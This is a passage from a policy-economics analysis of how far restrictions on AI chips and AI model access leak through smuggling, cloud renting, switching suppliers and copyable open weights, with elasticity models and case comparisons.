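Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. More than 580 Google employees urged their company to refuse classified work, but Google signed the next day, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Google had withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, so internal pressure may still stop particular projects. No published figures show whether Anthropic's refusal helped it hire or keep staff.

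The evidence from customers suggests the opposite, at least in the first weeks. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they feared being associated with it. Its revenue still grew quickly between May and July, but the California court had suspended most of the measures by then, and customers had other reasons to buy better models. If the appeals ruling stands, a developer considering refusal will know that it could lose defence contractors' business as well as the Pentagon's, but it can only guess at any extra sales from principled customers.

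## What the cases share, and where chips and models differ from ordinary goods

Buyers recovered at least some of the restricted supply in nearly every case, but the share varied widely. The evidence is best for ordinary goods, because customs officers record shipments, whereas nobody keeps public records of who rents chips or sends requests to a model.

| Restriction | Main response | How much buyers recovered | Evidence |
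|---|---|---|---|
| US tariffs on Chinese goods | factories moved to Vietnam, and some goods rerouted | rerouting made up about 9% of Vietnam's export growth | strong: shipment records |
| Allied sanctions on Russia | rerouting, and switching to neutral brands | about 60% for industrial goods, just over 40% for dual-use goods | strong: customs entries with trademarks |
| US controls on chipmaking equipment | extra purchases from Europe, Japan and Singapore | no meaningful rate, but rivals' sales rose by 37% to 66% | fair: stockpiling and new factories blur the cause |
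| US controls on AI chips | smuggling through Southeast Asia | perhaps 20% to 30% | weak: mostly two unproven cases |
| US controls on AI chips | renting chips abroad | perhaps another 25% | weak: few public records |
| US bans on the H20 and H200 | switching to Huawei and other Chinese makers | 30% to over 100%, depending on the measure | fair on sales, weak on cause |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on China | Chinese models and resold access | unknown | weak |
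| June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos | older Claude models | Anthropic kept about 95% of its traffic | fair: one platform and some payment data |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | other American developers | the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months | good on contracts, none on actual use |

These figures can't be ranked against each other. The Russian figures, for instance, are shares of lost trade by value, while the chip figures are shares of missing computing power.

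Trade records offer one check on chip smuggling that doesn't rely on journalists or prosecutors. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Because China counted the servers on arrival, servers that stayed in Malaysian data centres cannot explain the $3.2 billion gap. At roughly $17,000 per H100e, that sum would have bought about 190,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. However, some of the servers may have held no restricted chips, and Malaysia may have recorded others as exports to Hong Kong.

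### Speed, premiums and middlemen

Buyers responded fastest when they had nothing to rebuild. Traders needed two to four months to open routes into Russia, and OpenRouter's customers started using a new Chinese model within two days of its release. Rerouting through Vietnam took at least three quarters to appear, and rival equipment makers' sales did not clearly rise until after eight months. The Pentagon needed about seven months because contractors had built Claude into other systems.

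Premiums were higher for goods with few authorised sellers. Russians paid about 25% extra for Western brands that thousands of dealers stocked, while Chinese buyers paid 50% to 100% extra for smuggled AI chips. Renters abroad probably paid nothing extra until November 2026. The premium on smuggled chips probably applies mainly to newer ones. The low rents reported in China in 2024 were for A100s, a 2020 model. Chinese firms had legally bought nearly 200,000 of them. A server with eight A100s cost $6 an hour to rent in China and about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

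Rerouting created business for middlemen, many of them new firms. Epoch AI notes that every known case of chips leaving the legal supply chain involved a middleman. In the model cases, the middlemen were resellers and cloud companies. Buyers who switched suppliers did not need a middleman. This makes rerouting easier to disrupt than switching, because a government can threaten the middleman's bank or supply of goods. It has much less power over a Chinese company that buys from Huawei.

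Buyers also tended to stay with the same maker when they could. Chinese chipmakers bought ASML's older machines, Chinese internet companies ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards, and most of Anthropic's customers seem to have gone back to older versions of Claude. Viner's model does not include this response, because each country in it makes only one version of the good.

### Goods that are imperfect substitutes

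In 1969 the economist Paul Armington proposed treating goods from different countries as different products, even when they share a name. French and Chilean wine compete, but a buyer may want some of each. Economists usually combine this assumption with a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that buyers respond in the same proportion to a given change in relative price, whatever the starting point. With σ for the elasticity:

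quantity of B's good ÷ quantity of C's good = appeal × (C's price ÷ B's price)^σ

"Appeal" stands for everything except price that makes buyers prefer B's good, such as quality, reputation or familiarity. If a barrier makes B's good 50% more expensive, the quantity bought relative to C's falls by a factor of 1.5^σ, where σ is the elasticity. That factor is 2.25 if the elasticity is 2, and 11.4 if it is 6.

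Suppose a buyer has 20,000 to spend on chips, and makers A and B both charge 100 per chip. The buyer likes the two chips equally and buys 100 of each. The table shows what happens when B's price rises to 150, and how much more the buyer must pay to get the same work done. The last column gives that extra cost if B's chip becomes unavailable.

| Elasticity | B's chips bought | C's chips bought | Extra cost of the same work | Extra cost under a complete ban |
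|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73 | 90 | 24% | no limit |
| 1 | 67 | 100 | 22% | no limit |
| 2 | 53 | 120 | 20% | 100% |
| 6 | 16 | 177 | 12% | 15% |
| interchangeable | 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% |

When the elasticity is below 1, the price rise also reduces sales of C's chip. The two goods are then complements, as when Huawei lost access to advanced chips and bought fewer Japanese phone parts.

The price rise and the ban have similar effects if the elasticity is high, because buyers have largely left B in both cases. If it is low, the ban does far more harm. The general formula for a complete ban, with s for the share of spending that used to go to B, is:

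cost after the ban ÷ cost before = (1 − s)^(−1 ÷ (σ − 1)), for σ above 1

Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls. If that was its share of spending, a complete ban would raise the cost of computing by about 58% at an elasticity of substitution of 6, and tenfold at an elasticity of 2. Smuggling limits this increase. If buyers could get as many Nvidia chips as they wanted at twice the normal price, their costs would at most double. Rerouting therefore helps buyers most when the substitutes are poor.

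In the example of interchangeable chips, all the buyers switched to C's chip once rerouting cost more than 160, and further enforcement achieved nothing. This result is also weaker in the model, because when goods are imperfect substitutes, some buyers keep smuggling at 170 or 200. Further enforcement therefore still raises costs, though by less and less as fewer people buy smuggled chips.

### What sets the elasticity for chips

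Bonnet and colleagues used an elasticity of 5, a standard value for manufactured goods that differ between makers. They expect it to be lower for advanced chips with few substitutes, and they note that trade elasticities usually rise over time as firms adjust their supply chains.

The elasticity between two Nvidia chips is probably high, because they run the same software and a buyer can make up for a weaker chip by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster of B30As, a less powerful chip that might have been approved for China, would cost about 20% more than a cluster of Nvidia's leading B300s with the same total performance. A rule that banned the B300 and allowed the B30A would therefore work much like a 20% tariff.

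Chips from different makers are harder to substitute for one another. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. A buyer who makes up the difference with more Huawei chips also needs more electricity, more network equipment and engineers who know Huawei's software. But hardware explains only part of Nvidia's lead. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared each year's fastest chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and found that AMD and Intel had narrowed the gap without seriously threatening Nvidia's dominance.

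A government partly controls how much worse the legal substitute performs than the restricted chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent changes to the American rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Under the looser rule, buyers have much less reason to smuggle chips or convert their software to run on Huawei's.

### What sets the elasticity for API access

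Switching between models is much easier, but customers still seem to respond little to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. Because better models tend to cost more, this comparison across models hides much of the response to price.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by comparing companies that host the same model. When a host changed its price from one day to the next, its traffic moved in the opposite direction by a slightly larger percentage, an elasticity just above 1. This is surprisingly low for what should be the same product. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts differ in speed, the length of text they accept and how they handle errors, which offers a partial explanation. Many customers may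 also take days or weeks to notice a lower price, so the elasticity over a year is probably higher.

Demirer and colleagues also found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. If customers had found the two equally appealing and the elasticity were 1, open-weight models would have handled ten times as many tokens as closed models. In December 2025 they handled about a third as many (25% against 75%), so customers must have seen large advantages in closed models that the tests didn't measure. Those advantages can shrink quickly. By November 2026, six Chinese models handled 53% of OpenRouter's tokens.

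Customers may ignore a small price difference but still switch immediately to a better model. None of the top ten models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year. New Claude Sonnet models took most of their traffic from older ones and had little effect on other developers. Similarly, when the government blocked one Claude model in June 2026, the closest substitute for most customers was another Claude model. Blocking all of a developer's models harms customers more, as it did in China.

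*How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses a pricing model to predict that people with low-value work will move to cheap open models while those with high-value work stay with the expensive ones. The split between cheap and expensive work on OpenRouter matches this prediction. If a developer refuses to serve either group, the people with high-value work have the stronger reason to pay a reseller.

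### Chips scattered in small lots

AI chips are worth more when they work together, especially in training, whereas a tonne of steel is worth about the same whether it is stored in one warehouse or split among ten.

Smugglers often deliver in small lots. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight chips. C4ADS also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These purchases could support a laboratory's experiments but not the training of a leading model.

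Developers have tried to train models on scattered chips connected over the internet. The largest models trained this way used about a thousandth of the computing that leading models did, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, reports that the computing in these runs is growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. At that pace, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and would close in five years. Growth may well slow, though, because it started from very small runs.

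A developer with several large sites can connect its chips more easily than one with thousands of smuggled servers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that companies could train one leading model across data centres in different regions, each using a few hundred megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a 200-megawatt site holds 100,000 chips.

Without Nvidia's support, large clusters are even harder to set up. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* notes that a small research group may manage without this support, but companies with thousands of chips usually set them up with Nvidia's specialists. ChinaTalk is unsure how much smuggled computing power is usable in large clusters, and whether other engineers could solve the problems Nvidia won't.

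Leakage is therefore lower for training than for running finished models, though firms can partly get around this. A company with 10,000 legally bought chips in one building and 10,000 smuggled ones in small groups can serve its customers with the smuggled chips, which frees the legal ones for training. Its largest possible training run is still limited to the 10,000 chips in the building.

### Chips that last but fall behind

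Smuggled chips can work for years. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* describes a Chinese repair shop that fixes about 200 chips a month, usually charging around 10% of the original price. Many of the chips had run day and night training AI models.

AI chips lose relative value much faster than they wear out. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, a top chip has about a seventh of the newest one's speed after four years. Memory bandwidth, which matters more for running finished models, doubles only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so the same chip still has over 40% of the newest one's bandwidth. Stockpiled chips therefore lose their value for training long before they stop being useful for serving customers.

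The target's share of the world's computing power also falls unless it keeps buying more chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grows at that rate, a smuggled stock that makes up 3% of it will make up 1.2% after one year and 0.5% after two. Smuggling has to grow 2.5-fold each year to hold its share. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, which is slightly faster.

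Because chips become obsolete quickly, a leakage rate soon goes out of date. A temporary stop in smuggling is also more valuable for chips than for steel, because the buyers fall behind while they wait.

### Use without ownership

Leading AI developers normally rent their computing capacity. Cloud companies own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a Chinese developer who rents is not settling for an inferior arrangement.

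*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese firms rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is all the capacity that cloud companies could have rented out commercially, so the true amount is probably much closer to the lower one. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. If China would have held 20% of the world's AI computing power without the controls, renting 670,000 H100e would cover 21% of its shortfall, and renting 1.03 million would cover 32%.

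Rented chips also come in large connected clusters, an advantage that smuggled chips often lack. Distance does not seem to prevent Chinese firms from using these clusters for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk suspects it does. Training needs fast connections between the chips, not between the data centre and the developer, so a team in Beijing can start a run in Malaysia and wait weeks for the finished model. Laws against sending personal data abroad are a more serious obstacle.

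Before November 2026, renting therefore raised leakage most where smuggling worked worst, in training large models.

### Scarce chips go to other buyers

In Viner's simplest case, suppliers can make as much as anyone wants at the same cost. But AI chips are scarce, and very few firms can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. A third country that wanted to profit from a ban therefore could not easily start making the chips itself.

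The Institute for Progress reports that demand for every main input to AI chips far exceeded supply in 2026, and that some customers offered twice the regular price. Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to newer chips for American buyers. By this reasoning, a chip withheld from China goes to another buyer, most likely in the United States, which has about 75% of the world's AI computing.

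Suppose factories can make 1,000 chips, and the restricting country buys 700, the target 200 and the rest of the world 100. A ban withholds the 200, but the target smuggles in 50. If the remaining 150 go to the restricting country, its lead over the target grows from 3.5 to 1 to 17 to 1. For an ordinary good, the factories would make 150 fewer and the lead would be 14 to 1. The leakage rate is 25% in both cases, but the restricting country gains a larger lead when supply is scarce.

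Scarcity also means that a seller loses less revenue to a ban. The American companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied did not find new customers to replace those in China, but a chipmaker with a waiting list can replace lost customers at once, at least until supply catches up with demand.

Competing with lawful customers for the same chips raises smugglers' costs. Part of the high price of a smuggled chip may therefore reflect a worldwide shortage, in which case a tariff equivalent based on the list price would be too high. It would be better to use the price that buyers elsewhere actually pay.

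The hundreds of thousands of H200s in storage in Hong Kong are an exception. Making them used scarce manufacturing capacity, but as of November 2026 neither Chinese nor American developers were running them. When two governments impose restrictions, chips that would have gone to another buyer under a single ban can go to waste.

### Software that ties users to one maker

A steel buyer can change supplier with the next order, but a company that has written its software for Nvidia's chips must convert it before Huawei's chips are of much use. The conversion costs the same whether the company then buys a hundred chips or a million.

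Suppose a firm needs 10,000 Nvidia chips a year. A smuggled Nvidia chip costs 175, and enough Huawei chips to do the same work as one cost 160. Converting the software costs 300,000 once. Switching saves 150,000 a year, which recovers the conversion cost in two years. A firm that expects the ban to end next year will keep buying smuggled chips. A firm that needs only 1,000 chips a year would take 20 years to recover the cost, and by then it would have replaced its chips several times.

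Software therefore pushes small buyers towards smuggling and large ones towards domestic suppliers. It also keeps the elasticity low until firms have paid for the conversion, so a ban that lasts only a few months will divert few customers.

Models create a weaker version of this problem. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms had used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those still sent over 90% of their requests to one model. Firms that have tested an alternative can move to it much faster than a firm with an Nvidia cluster can switch to Huawei chips.

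### Weights that anyone can copy

Copying a file costs almost nothing, so one copy of a model's weights can supply everyone, whereas smuggled chips supply only their buyers. After a developer publishes the weights, no later restriction can make them scarce again.

Demirer and colleagues report that the number of companies hosting models grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, and that some open-weight models were each available from more than 20 companies. A customer refused by one host can turn to many others, so the leakage rate for a published model is close to 100%, apart from differences in service between hosts.

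Theft would have the same effect on a closed model if the thief published the weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing weights. Developers have presumably improved their security since then, but they must still prevent every theft, whereas chip controls can do some good even if officials miss most smuggling.

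Copies of a model still need chips to run. Suppose one working copy of a large model takes 16 H100s. A thief who wants to run 10,000 copies at once needs 160,000 H100s, about a quarter of the computing power that smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Chip controls therefore limit how widely the target can use a model even after it has the weights. They do little against a user who needs only one copy, such as a small group of hackers.

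### Access that the seller can end

A developer can close a customer's account and a data centre can end a lease, but neither Nvidia nor the US government can switch off a chip that has reached a Chinese buyer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls are based on the assumption that officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do this.

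Engineers have proposed building such checks into the chip, for example with a secure counter that records how many calculations the chip has done and stops it when its licence runs out. Ansari cites an estimate that developing this hardware would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry it. Widespread use is therefore five and a half to eight years away. Chips already in China would lack the counter, but at the present rate of progress the newest chips would be at least 14 times as fast by then, so the old ones would matter less each year, as they do for smugglers.

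The power to cut off access reduces leakage only if the seller can keep the customer out, so it works better for rented chips than for models, whose resellers can open new accounts. It may also increase diversion before any cutoff, because customers arrange backups in case of an order like the one in June.

### Which departures weaken diversion and which strengthen it

The leakage rate depends on what the chips are used for. In the earlier hypothetical ban on 1,000 H100s, buyers recovered 200 H100e by smuggling, 150 by renting and 200 from domestic chips. All 550 can run finished models, so the leakage rate for that use is 55%. But if a developer wants to train a model that needs 300 H100e in one place, the smuggled chips may be too scattered and the domestic ones may lack suitable software. In that case the developer can use only the 150 rented ones, so the leakage rate for this work is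 15% and the model cannot be trained.

Scarce supply and software keep chip buyers from switching to another maker as much as the simple theory predicts. The need for large clusters limits how much smuggling can replace, and smugglers must keep bringing in new chips as older ones become obsolete. But renting gives buyers modern chips in large clusters without any smuggling. A ban on shipments alone therefore leaks more than a comparison with steel or cars would suggest, while a ban that also covers rentals probably leaks less.

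Diversion is much stronger for models because they can be copied. Any number of refused customers can run a rival's published weights, limited only by the chips they have, and the rival does not have to build a factory first. Lock-in is also weak. The main limit on diversion is quality, because a restriction on the best closed models remains effective until an open-weight rival can do the same job.
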